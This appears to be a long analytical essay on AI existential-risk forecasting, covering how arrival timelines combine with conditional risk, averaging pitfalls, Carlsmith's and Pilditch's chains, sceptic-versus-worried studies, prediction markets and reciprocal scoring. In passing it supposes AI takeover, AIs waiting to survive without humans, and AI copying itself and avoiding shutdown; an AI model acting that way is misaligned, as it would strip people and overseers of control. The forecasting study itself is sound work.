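Applying the same r(t) to a fast timeline and a slow one shows how much of the disagreement about total risk could come from arrival dates alone. The slow timeline below rounds the expert panel's forecast and adds a guess of 3% for arrival before 2030. The fast one assumes a 50% chance of arrival before 2028, the middle of the range from Lifland and colleagues, and a 75% chance before 2030. Its later figures are also guesses. The values of r(t) are Lifland's risk estimates from 2022.

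| AGI arrives | Risk if it does | Slow timeline | Contribution | Fast timeline | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 60% | 3% | 1.8 | 75% | 45 |
| 2030–40 | 55% | 18% | 9.9 | 15% | 8.3 |
| 2040–60 | 50% | 32% | 16 | 7% | 3.5 |
| 2060–2100 | 45% | 27% | 12.2 | 3% | 1.4 |
| Not before 2100 | Not counted | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | | 100% | About 40 | 100% | About 58 |

The totals differ by 18 points, and about half of this gap comes from the 20% chance on the slow timeline that AGI doesn't arrive this century, rather than from early arrival. If AGI arrived after 2100 in all those cases, with the same 45% risk, the slow total would rise to 49% and the gap would shrink to nine points.

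The risk from arrival before 2030 differs by a factor of 25 between these two timelines. Two people who hold them could agree on how dangerous AI is at every arrival date, yet only one would put the risk to humanity from AI built in the next three years at nearly 50%.

With the steeper illustrative curve, the total risk is about 16% on the slow timeline and 43% on the fast one. Under this curve, disagreement about when AGI will arrive also matters for the total, because AGI in the 2040s or later carries less than a third of the risk of AGI before 2030.

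These calculations don't show what the panel or the AI Futures Project thinks the total risk is. The experts would use much lower risks than Lifland's, and his figures are four years old.

### When the risk curve has to change too

So far, only f(t) has changed from one sum to the next. In practice, news that shortens a timeline forecast is often also evidence about how dangerous an early AGI would be, in which case r(t) has to change too.

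The change in the total is the change in f multiplied by the old r, plus the change in r multiplied by the new f. In Lifland's sum, the shorter timeline adds four points through f. If the same news also made him raise the risk by five points in every period, perhaps because he now expected a faster takeoff, the total would rise by another five points, and the change in r would contribute more than the change in f.

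Leaving r unchanged is especially misleading when takeoff speed affects both the arrival date and the risk. Suppose again that the risk is 40% with a fast takeoff and 10% with a slow one, and that superintelligence arrives before 2030 in 60% of fast-takeoff worlds and 20% of slow-takeoff worlds. If the two kinds of takeoff are equally likely, the chance of arrival before 2030 is 40%. The risk is 32.5% given arrival before 2030 and 20% given a later arrival, which makes the overall risk 25%.

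Two pieces of news could each raise the chance of arrival before 2030 to 52%. One is evidence that AI greatly speeds up AI research, which would also raise the chance of a fast takeoff to 80%. The other is a new chip factory, which would bring arrival forward in some scenarios but wouldn't affect takeoff speed.

| | Before the news | AI speeds up research | New chip factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fast takeoff | 50% | 80% | 50% |
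| Chance of arrival before 2030 | 40% | 52% | 52% |
| Total if only the timeline is replaced | 25% | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| Correct total | 25% | 34% | 25% |

Replacing only the timeline gives 26.5% whether the news is about research or chips. This greatly understates the increase from the research news and shows an increase from the chip news when there is none.

METR's report is mostly news that affects takeoff too, because it concerns AI speeding up its own development, which would drive a fast takeoff. Lifland's reaction, which thezvi quotes, covered both the timeline and the risk. His median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, and he became very worried that humanity might no longer control its future within three to twelve months. Lifland and colleagues also wrote that companies are not on track to align such a researcher, and that using a misaligned one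 to build its successors would put humanity in an extremely bad position.

It is unclear how far statements like these change r(t). Lifland may always have thought that AI arriving in 2027 would be very dangerous, and now consider that date more likely. In that case, r(t) is unchanged. If the evidence has also made him think that a 2027 arrival is more dangerous than he used to believe, r(t) is now higher for that year. He hasn't published new risk estimates for each period, so readers can't tell whether r(t) has changed.

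New information can also move the two forecasts in opposite directions. When the AI Futures Project revised its model in August, it accounted for the need to train a model before developers benefit from better software. This made very fast takeoffs less likely, even though the group's timelines became slightly shorter. But an evaluation of AI's skill at research led Lifland to assume that this skill would improve faster. Someone who updated only the arrival dates in an earlier calculation would have missed both changes.

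### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically possible. Its f(t) therefore leaves out the chance that governments or companies slow AI down, so the sum should use an r(t) that leaves this out too.

A forecaster can find the total risk by calculating the risk separately with and without a slowdown, then weighting each result by the probability of that scenario. If the total risk is 50% without a slowdown and 20% with one, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown, the overall risk is 42.5%. Combining the fast timeline with a risk estimate that assumes a careful slowdown would be inconsistent, because the two forecasts describe different scenarios.

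Paul Christiano's forecasts of November 2026 depend on this distinction. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano hopes they will do better, but considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of takeover, in which AI systems are in control and even the US president cannot stop them.

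Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Multiplying this by the 50% chance of a takeover given such a system yields a 17% chance that the system arrives within the year and a takeover follows. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports a lower figure for takeover.

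These numbers are compatible. The 10% may allow for a slowdown, which the 1 in 3 excludes, and an AI that could overthrow a government might take more than a year to do it. A 40% chance that people slow AI down enough to prevent its arrival that year would lower 17% to 10%. But Christiano gave the figures in different settings and may not have derived one from the others, so a reader can't recover his r(t) by dividing 10% by a third.

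None of these is a forecast of extinction. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover. If a quarter of takeovers eventually led to extinction, as Greenblatt guesses, a 10% risk of takeover would mean a 2.5% risk of extinction. According to Mother Jones, the idea of AI overthrowing a government within months is an outlier even among people who worry about extreme risks, most of whom think such dangers are more likely to be a few years away.

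### Working backwards from a catastrophe

If AI causes a catastrophe, the probability that the AI responsible arrived in a given period is that period's contribution divided by the total, or fᵢrᵢ ÷ P.

In Lifland's sum, the periods before 2040 contribute 0.65, 4.8 and 15.4 points, or 20.85 of the total 50.45. AGI that arrives before 2040 therefore accounts for 41% of his probability of catastrophe. This share is different from the chance that AGI arrives before 2040 and leads to catastrophe, which is about 21% in his forecast, and from the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives before 2040, which is about 56%.

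The 41% share is only slightly higher than the 37% chance Lifland gave for arrival before 2040. The two would be equal if r(t) were flat. With the same timeline, the steeper illustrative curve raises the share of the risk that comes from arrival before 2040 to 56%. With the shorter timeline, that share is 73% on Lifland's curve and 85% on the steeper one.

A forecaster could also find the slope of r(t) by making two forecasts, one of when AGI will arrive and one of when it would have arrived if it led to catastrophe. Dividing the second forecast by the first, period by period, gives each period's risk relative to the average. For Lifland, the 2030s account for 28% of the probability of arrival and 30.5% of the probability of catastrophe, so their risk is 1.09 times the average. This matches the 55% risk for the 2030s divided by the 50.45% average risk.

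Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) comes close to asking for that second forecast, but it asks when the last human will die. In a copy from 22 February 2025, 66 forecasters gave a median of March 2046, with a 25% chance by November 2032 and a 75% chance by January 2101.

Lifland's figures put the median arrival date for an AGI that leads to catastrophe at about 2047, if arrivals are spread evenly within each period. This is close to the Metaculus forecasters' date of 2046, but probably by coincidence, because he was dating the arrival of AGI in futures that end in any existential catastrophe, and they were dating the end of an extinction.

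Superintelligence can arrive years before it kills people. In the ending of *AI 2027* where companies keep racing, it arrives in 2027 but people die in 2030. Lifland explained on AXRP that the AIs wait until they can almost certainly survive without humans. Adding three years to his median arrival date of 2047 gives a median date of death of about 2050.

Ignoring the gap between AI's arrival and extinction can make early arrival look safer than late arrival, which the forecasts don't support. The Metaculus list from October 2026 gives a 50% chance that the first general AI arrives by November 2030, but the question about the last human gives at most a 25% chance of death by then. If both dates were for the same event, early AI would carry half the average risk and later AI one and a half times the average, making early arrival a third as dangerous as late arrival. The dates can't be compared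 this way because people need time to die after AI arrives, and because the copies of the two forecasts were made 20 months apart, while expected arrival dates were moving closer.

If a forecaster combines the fast timeline with Lifland's risks, 77% of their probability of catastrophe comes from AI that arrives before 2030. If they also put the median date of the last death at 2046, they must expect extinction to come more than 16 years after the AI arrives in at least a third of the catastrophes that such early AI causes.

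## Why do forecasts from different people and sources fit together badly?

Multiplying the chance of arrival by the risk given arrival gives a valid total risk when both numbers come from one consistent forecaster. But people who want a total often have to take the two numbers from different groups, or use one group's averages. The product can then be a number that none of the forecasters believes.

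### Averaging before multiplying

Suppose one forecaster gives superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving this century and a 50% risk of killing everyone if it does, for a total risk of 40%. Another gives it a 20% chance of arriving and a 2% risk, for a total of 0.4%. The average of their totals is 20.2%. But averaging their arrival chances and their risks separately gives 50% and 26%, which multiply to 13%.

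The 7.2 percentage points are missing because the forecaster who expects superintelligence also assigns it a higher risk, and averaging the two columns separately loses that link. If the forecasters swapped their risk estimates, their totals would be 1.6% and 10%, which average 5.8%. The product of the averages would still be 13%, which would be 7.2 points too high.

Statisticians call this gap the covariance. In the example, each chance of arrival is 30 points from its average and each risk is 24 points from its average, so the gap is 30% of 24 points, or 7.2 points.

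If superintelligence arrives, the pair should put the risk of extinction at 40.4%, not 26%. Its arrival would be evidence for the forecaster who gave it an 80% chance, so that forecaster's view should then get four times the weight of the other's. Multiplying 40.4% by the pair's average chance of arrival, 50%, gives the correct total risk of 20.2%.

In real groups, the link between expecting AGI sooner and giving a higher risk is weaker. Among the AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, the correlation was only 0.25. With that correlation and the same spread of views, the gap in the example would shrink to 1.8 points. It could be even smaller, because those leaders estimated total risk, and someone who expects AGI sooner may give a higher total without thinking AGI itself is more dangerous.

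The order of averaging and multiplying also matters with other kinds of average. Lifland combined Samotsvety's forecasts with the geometric mean of the odds. That method gives 4.9% when applied to the two totals in the example. It gives 50% and 12.5% when applied separately to the probabilities of arrival and the risks, and these multiply to 6.3%, so averaging first now makes the total too high.

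Forecasters disagree about which average to use. In the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, one commenter saw decent theoretical and empirical arguments for the geometric mean of odds but noted that Toby Ord had objected to it. Another asked whether any bet would justify it. Someone who thinks the two forecasters are equally likely to be right should bet on extinction at 20.2%, the ordinary average. With either method, it is safer to work out each person's total before combining the totals.

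### Medians that do not multiply

Superforecasters who took the follow-up survey to the 2022 tournament gave a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, and 1% for extinction if AGI arrives by 2070. If one person gave both answers, they could put the chance of AGI by 2070 at no more than 22.5%, because a higher chance would by itself imply an extinction risk above 0.225%.

Yet Hadshar reports superforecaster medians of about 21% for AGI by 2050 and 75% by 2100. A straight line between those points reaches 42% in 2070, nearly twice the maximum.

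Most of this conflict probably comes from the definition of AGI. The 21% and 75% are forecasts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. The follow-up survey used a much more demanding test, based on AI replacing human labour. On that test, the superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. Multiplying this by 1% gives 0.13%, and the rest of the 0.225% could come from AGI that arrives later and from weaker AI. The AI experts' answers are also consistent, since 20% multiplied by 6% is 1.2%, which is below their 2%.

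The table shows what happens if a reader multiplies the superforecasters' 1% by each of their timeline forecasts.

| Event | Superforecasters who answered | Median chance | Multiplied by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 27–32 | 20.5% | 0.21% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 27–32 | 74.8% | 0.75% |
| One system passes a two-hour Turing test and three other tests by 2060 | 32–34 | 50% | 0.50% |
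| Cheap AI can replace human labour, or has a comparable effect, by 2070 | 78 | 13% | 0.13% |
| World output in one year exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, by 2070 | 78 | 3.8% | 0.04% |

The highest product is about twenty times the lowest, although every number comes from superforecasters in the same project.

The samples also differ. Superforecasters who answered both the Bostrom question and the survey had almost the same medians on the Bostrom question as the whole group that answered it, so the people who skipped the survey don't explain the conflict. But about fifty superforecasters took the survey and didn't answer the Bostrom question, and they may expect AGI later than the others do.

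Some of the mismatch could also arise because the follow-up question didn't say that AI had to cause the extinction. If half of the 1% came from nuclear war and other dangers, the maximum chance of AGI by 2070 would double to 45%, just above the 42% on the straight line.

Even when the same people answer perfectly matched questions, their medians need not multiply.

| | Chance of arrival | Risk given arrival | Total risk |
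|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Ben | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Chloe | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Median | 60% | 5% | 1% |

Each of the three is consistent, but the median arrival and the median risk multiply to 3%, three times the median total. A reader who saw only the bottom row might conclude that the group contradicted itself.

Some mismatches reveal a contradiction. In the follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a median chance of 3.8% for transformative AI by 2070, which the survey defined as growth in world output above 15% in a year. They gave 3% for growth that fast by 2100. The AI experts gave 15% for 2070 and 5% for 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so a consistent person can't give a lower chance for 2100 than for 2070. If everyone in a group is consistent, the group's median can't be lower for 2100 either.

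The same number of people answered both questions, so some of them probably contradicted themselves or read the questions differently. The words "transformative AI" may have made people think of powerful AI in general and pay less attention to the growth threshold. Forecasters may not use a definition even when it is printed in the question.

### Comparing a conditional figure with an unconditional one

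Samotsvety (2022) gave a 38% chance of existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrives by 2070, and a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. The second forecast isn't conditional on powerful AI arriving, so dividing it by the first doesn't give takeover's share of the group's overall AI risk. The newsletter Future Matters divided them this way and concluded that the share was roughly two-thirds.

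The group had also given transformative AI an 81% chance of arriving by 2100. Dividing 25% by 81% gives a 31% chance of takeover if transformative AI arrives, and 31 is about 82% of 38. After Lifland pointed out the mistake, the newsletter changed its text to "roughly four fifths".

The corrected share is approximate, because the 31% is conditional on arrival by 2100 and the 38% on arrival by 2070. If Samotsvety's members thought earlier arrival more dangerous, their chance of takeover given AGI by 2070 would be above 31%, and takeover would make up more than 82% of the risk. The share also depends on which forecasters are included. The five members without earlier ties to effective altruism gave 14% for takeover, 86% for transformative AI and 23% for catastrophe given AGI. Their corrected share is 71%, compared with 61% if 14 is divided by 23 without the correction.

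The mistake was fairly small here because the group thought transformative AI was likely. For forecasters who gave it a 20% chance of arriving, the same comparison would understate takeover's share of the risk by a factor of five.

### Chains that begin with arrival

Some forecasters divide the risk into more than two steps. The best-known example is a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some important tasks, make plans, and understand the world well enough to gain power over people. Carlsmith estimated the chance of each step, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

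| Step, by 2070 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that only look safe enough to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
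| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith no longer fully endorses these numbers, but other forecasts often cite them, sometimes for the wrong event. Hadshar, for instance, lists the 14% beside the tournament's forecasts of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity. The 14% is the chance of AI doing a trillion dollars of damage, which could happen without anyone dying.

A reader who now expects such systems much sooner might replace the 65% with 95% and leave the rest unchanged, which would raise the total from 5.1% to 7.5%. Even 100% would raise it only to 7.9%, so in this calculation timelines have little effect on the total.

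However, anyone who changes Carlsmith's first number also needs to reconsider the later ones, because he estimated them for systems that could arrive at any time up to 2070. If the systems arrived in 2028, researchers would have had less time to make them safe, and companies might be more likely to release dangerous ones. Raising the first step, as well as the third from 40% to 60% and the fourth from 65% to 75%, brings the total to 13%. The fixed end date of 2070 also gives an early AI more time to disempower humanity than a late one.

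Toby Pilditch, a specialist in modelling complex inferences, argues that multiplying single estimates along a chain hides causes that affect several steps at once. Warning shots, for example, could make people less eager to use AI and also help them make it safer. He adds that a single number for each step hides how much experts disagree, and that errors compound from one step to the next.

In one of Pilditch's examples, AGI has a 30% chance of being feasible and an 80% chance of being built if it is, so the overall chance that someone builds it is 24%. He then adds a 60% chance that people will want AGI. If AGI is feasible, he assumes that someone builds it 90% of the time when people want it and 5% of the time when they don't. The overall chance then drops to about 17%.

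On his second set of guesses, the chance that someone builds a feasible AGI is 56%, so the difference arises because the original 80% was too high, not because the numbers were multiplied. Multiplying along a chain is correct whenever each number properly accounts for the steps before it. Pilditch's criticism is more convincing as a warning that people find such numbers hard to judge, and that spelling out the causes may expose a bad guess.

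His alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, with a probability for each effect under every combination of its causes. He gave most of the inputs a range instead of a single value and ran the network 10,000 times for each date. This produced a 32% chance that someone will have built AGI by 2070, a 5.3% risk of existential catastrophe if they have, and a total risk of 1.7%. The first two figures multiply to the third because they come from the same network and describe the same AGI, but the tournament's medians are not guaranteed to multiply this way.

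For 2100, the total is 6.5% and the risk given AGI is 11.2%. Pilditch assumed that AI would become harder to understand and society more vulnerable to it over time, so the result isn't independent evidence that later arrival is more dangerous. He also notes that the network doesn't account for when AGI was built, so the two conditional figures aren't points on r(t).

Pilditch's total for 2070 is about a third of Carlsmith's, and much of the difference comes from his inputs. For example, he assumes AGI needs both affordable hardware and a workable design. He gives each a 65% chance by 2070 and treats them as independent, which leaves only a 42% chance of having both. Rapid progress in AI research would probably help with both, and he warns about this kind of shared cause. If the two always came together, his chance of AGI by 2070 would rise to about 49% and his total risk to 2.6%. He also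 guessed a 20% chance that the systems an AI operates in would be vulnerable enough for it to cause a catastrophe, and doubling that guess would double the total.

Carlsmith's chain drew several critics, most of whom thought it made the risk look too low. Six steps that each seem 80% likely multiply to only 26%, so a long list of steps can make a fairly plausible story look improbable. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* makes a similar objection to another writer's five-stage estimate and calls the error the multi-stage fallacy.

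Lifland objects in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith breaks the path to catastrophe into steps when he could have done the same for the path to lasting safety. This choice can change the forecast a lot. If safety requires six things to go right and each is 90% likely, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 47%.

Carlsmith replied to such criticism that it can be hard to see how many things an argument requires when it isn't split into premises. He accepted that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, but doubted that such cases made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, his total would be about 10%. He also held his 5% estimate loosely, giving a range from 0.1% to 40%. That range is far wider than any change that a better method of multiplying would make.

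### How much of the disagreement is about timing?

If people disagreed about the total risk only because they expected AI at different times, they would agree once they adopted the same timeline. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, is the most thorough study of why worried and sceptical forecasters disagree.

Each group had eleven members. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the 2022 tournament, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, they all read background material, argued online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

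Neither group's median forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 changed much: the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how politicians and the public reacted to AI that spring, not to the sceptics' arguments.

Expectations about whether powerful AI will arrive this century explain none of the gap. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans in nearly all economically relevant domains by 2100, slightly higher than the worried group's 88%. Assuming that such AI arrives would therefore barely raise the sceptics' estimate of the risk, and would raise the worried group's only to about 23%.

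The groups disagreed about how soon AI would change the world. The worried group gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Every sceptic gave a lower probability than anyone in the worried group. But according to Rosenberg and colleagues, settling this question would probably drive the groups further apart. Ten participants thought such growth would make existential catastrophe more likely, and the other four saw no effect. Eight thought growth would make catastrophe less likely, for example because it would show that people could control powerful AI.

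Timing matters much more for the wider set of bad outcomes that the groups forecast over the next thousand years.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The sceptics' column adds up to about 110%, which is possible because medians needn't add up to 100%. If we take their overall risk as 30%, they place about a quarter of it before 2100, while the worried group places seven-eighths of its 40% there. With the same 30% but the worried group's timing, the sceptics would put the risk before 2100 at 26%. This would shrink the gap between the groups' pre-2100 forecasts from 27 points to 9, so timing accounts for roughly two-thirds of it.

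The same calculation suggests that timing explains very little of the disagreement about existential catastrophe. If the sceptics spread that risk over time as they spread the wider set, their 0.12% by 2100 would correspond to about 0.5% over a thousand years. Even if seven-eighths of that risk fell in this century, their forecast for 2100 would be only 0.4%, compared with the worried group's 20%. The sceptics may expect existential catastrophe to come later than other disasters, in which case timing would explain more. But the groups also disagreed widely about severity. The worried group gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%.

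The sceptics thought AI might surpass humans at most mental work without soon taking over, because some important tasks could still need people, robots could develop more slowly than software, and companies could take a long time to put new systems to use. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4% in the worried group. One sceptic said he would see the risk very differently if the question covered the next few centuries. The worried group replied that AI would speed up its own development and could act in the physical world through people and computer systems, without robots.

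A few participants said how faster progress would change their forecasts. The researchers asked them to imagine that by 2030 an organisation such as METR had found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. One worried participant started from a 35% risk and added ten percentage points because such a finding would mean shorter timelines. Others thought shorter timelines would raise the risk but discovering the danger in a test would lower it, and they weren't sure which effect was larger.

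Of the questions that the researchers could check by 2030, whether METR would find these abilities was expected to do the most to narrow the gap between a typical pair of forecasters from opposite groups, but only by about 5%. The sceptics would raise their median forecast to 1% if METR found the abilities, but they thought there was only a 1% chance of that happening. Most of the expected narrowing comes from the possibility that METR finds nothing, in which case the worried group's median would fall from 25% to about 23%.

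The two groups also remained divided over whether advanced AI would tend to develop goals that gave it a reason to kill people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics doubted that arguments with many steps could predict such things and preferred to wait for demonstrations. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary agreed, saying that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. Another noticed that the worried group began its account of its own position by claiming that survival requires many things to go right, which the sceptics left out of their summary of that position. The sceptics were instead asking how many things would have to happen for AI to kill everyone.

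## Can anyone tell whether these forecasts are any good?

Nobody can check a 30% chance of extinction the way they can check a weather forecast. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of a few hundred days, it should rain on about three in ten of them. But superintelligence can arrive for the first time only once, and if humans went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecast.

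### Bets that cannot pay

Suppose a prediction market charges 5 cents for a contract that pays $1 if humans are extinct by the end of 2040. A trader who thinks extinction is 30% likely would expect the contract to pay 30 cents on average, but she can't gain from buying it, because she loses her 5 cents if humanity survives and won't be alive to spend the dollar if it doesn't.

A trader in a prediction market on human extinction would do better to bet against it, even if she thought it was 90% likely. A "no" contract costs 95 cents and pays $1 if humanity survives, so she gains 5 cents in every future where she can use the money. If enough traders reason like this, the price of "yes" falls towards zero whatever they believe.

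Many traders wouldn't buy "no" either, because it ties up their money for so long. At 4% interest a year, a dollar paid at the end of 2040 is worth about 58 cents at the end of 2026. Traders who want that return wouldn't pay more than 58 cents for "no", so "yes" could cost as much as 42 cents without giving them a reason to correct the price. For a contract that runs to 2100, "yes" could cost as much as 94 cents.

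People who buy "yes" anyway are mostly expressing an opinion. When Kendiukhov posted a list of Manifold markets on AI doom, a reader replied that the markets are in effect polls, weighted by how much play money each person has.

Prices become even less reliable when few people trade. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human* has eight prices for the chance that AI reduces the human population below 5,000, each assuming that an earlier event does or doesn't happen. Almost no one has traded on them. The price is 13% if revenue from deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, doubles every two years until 2030, and 5% if it doesn't, so the overall risk can be at most 13%. But the price is 45% if developers shut down an AI before 2050 for seeking power, and 13% if they don't, so the overall risk must be at least 13%. Both limits can hold only if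 the revenue growth is certain and the shutdown is impossible.

Two people can avoid the payoff problem if the optimist pays first. Suppose he gives the trader $100 now, and she repays a larger sum at the end of 2040 if they are both alive. Ignoring interest, she should be willing to promise up to $143, because she sees only a 70% chance of having to repay it. But over 14 years, the extra $43 amounts to only about 2.6% a year. Ordinary differences in how much people trust each other to repay a loan could easily hide it.

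Points on forecasting sites have the same weakness. The Metaculus question about when AGI will arrive runs until 2125, and nearly everyone who has answered it will be dead by then, whatever AI does.

Forecasts that depend on the arrival date are also hard to check, because a conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition fails. Lifland's readers gave a risk for each of five arrival periods. AGI can first arrive in only one of them, so at least four of each reader's five answers can never be scored. The slope of r(t) compares the risks at two different dates, and no outcome can test both.

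Even seeing humanity survive superintelligence would reveal little about which forecasts were better. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2030 and humanity survives. Someone who had put the risk of extinction at 10% would have given survival a 90% chance, and someone who had put it at 40% would have given survival a 60% chance, so the outcome favours the lower forecast by only 1.5 to 1. Extinction would favour the higher forecast by 4 to 1, but no one would be alive to observe it.

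### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

Reciprocal scoring can be used without knowing the outcome, because it compares forecasts with other people's forecasts. On the 2022 tournament's questions about years after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. They scored higher when these predictions were closer. The method is meant to make participants work out what the evidence supports in order to guess what careful forecasters will conclude.

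This stops working when a participant expects the others to be wrong. If she is sure the risk is 10% but expects the median superforecaster to say 0.4%, she scores best by predicting 0.4%. She can still record 10% as her own forecast, but its accuracy doesn't affect her score.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews two studies of reciprocal scoring that Karger and colleagues published in 2021. One study randomly assigned forecasters to a reciprocal score, a score based on the real outcome, or no score. The reciprocal group was significantly more accurate than the group without a score. It was slightly less accurate than the group scored on real outcomes, but that difference could easily have been chance, and it spent as much time and consulted as many sources as that group. However, the review notes that the set-up differed from reciprocal scoring as originally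 described, and that tests in other settings would be useful. The other study had no observable outcome, so it could only demonstrate how to use the method.

Hadshar reports that tournament participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The table compares the best-scoring fifth's median forecasts for 2100 with those of their whole group.

| Group | Extinction from AI, everyone | Extinction from AI, best fifth | AI kills over 10% of people, everyone | AI kills over 10% of people, best fifth |
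|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% | 12% | 3% |

These lower figures deserve more weight if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also better at predicting events. Hadshar cites evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for forecasts out to 2100.

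The scores may also just reflect how well forecasters knew their peers. Superforecasters beat experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts; the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

People also tend to assume that others think as they do. An expert who put extinction at 0.3% could have guessed the superforecasters' median without special insight, while one who put it at 20% would have had to imagine a very different view. This alone could have moved the less worried experts up the ranking. The experts' best fifth also contained only five people, so its median is a single person's answer.

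The best-scoring superforecasters gave nearly the same probability of a catastrophe as the rest, but their probability of extinction was less than a quarter of the others'. The main difference seems to be that the best scorers doubt an AI catastrophe would kill everyone.

The institute's later expert panel shows another way that predicting people can differ from predicting events. Its members forecast what share of the panel would eventually choose each of three scenarios as the best match for reality. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* objects that the institute reported these shares as probabilities. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose slow progress should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure. In a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the same critic says the institute has agreed to correct a simpler mistake, which was not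 explaining that each figure was for a scenario being the best match for reality, not for everything in it coming true.

### Events that would change forecasters' minds

Another approach is to find questions that bear on extinction but will be answered much sooner. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters, mostly for about an hour each. Each gave a probability that AI causes extinction by 2100, then named plausible events that would greatly change it. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with a new probability of extinction at the end of each branch.

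The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical about extinction from AI, spent about a minute on each, and most then answered 13 of them more carefully. They also answered ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold for comparison.

The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate of the risk. It depends both on how likely the event is and on how much it would change the estimate. The study reports it as the share of the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average:

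share = 1 − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)] ÷ H(p)

Here p is the current probability of extinction, c is the chance of the event, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of extinction if the event does and doesn't happen. H measures uncertainty: H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). H is zero when the forecaster is certain and highest when p is 50%.

Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 1% and considers three possible events.

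| Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 20% | 0.81% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 20% | 0.998% | 0.08% |

A rare but alarming event can be more worth asking about than a common, minor one, unless it will almost certainly not happen.

By this measure, the new questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in forty. For questions that resolve between 2040 and 2070, the new ones were on average eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

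The next table shows some of the events that changed estimates most. The experts are a separate group of 11 people worried about AI, and only four to six of them answered each question.

| Event | Superforecasters: average chance | Superforecasters: risk multiplied by | Experts: average chance | Experts: risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work | 16% | 13 | 37% | 1.9 |
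| By 2030, experts think pathogens that could cause extinction will soon be feasible and cheap | 39% | 1.9 | 25% | 0.8 |
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people, which nobody intended, and the world's response does little | 6% | 23 | Not asked | Not asked |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI that sought power | 38% | 2.4 | 54% | 1.4 |
| By 2070, AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians neglect it | 38% | 1.3 | 19% | 4.2 |
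| By 2070, no aligned AGI exists | 34% | 0.8 | 46% | 1.5 |

The last event made the experts more worried and the superforecasters less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that superforecasters took the absence of an aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all.

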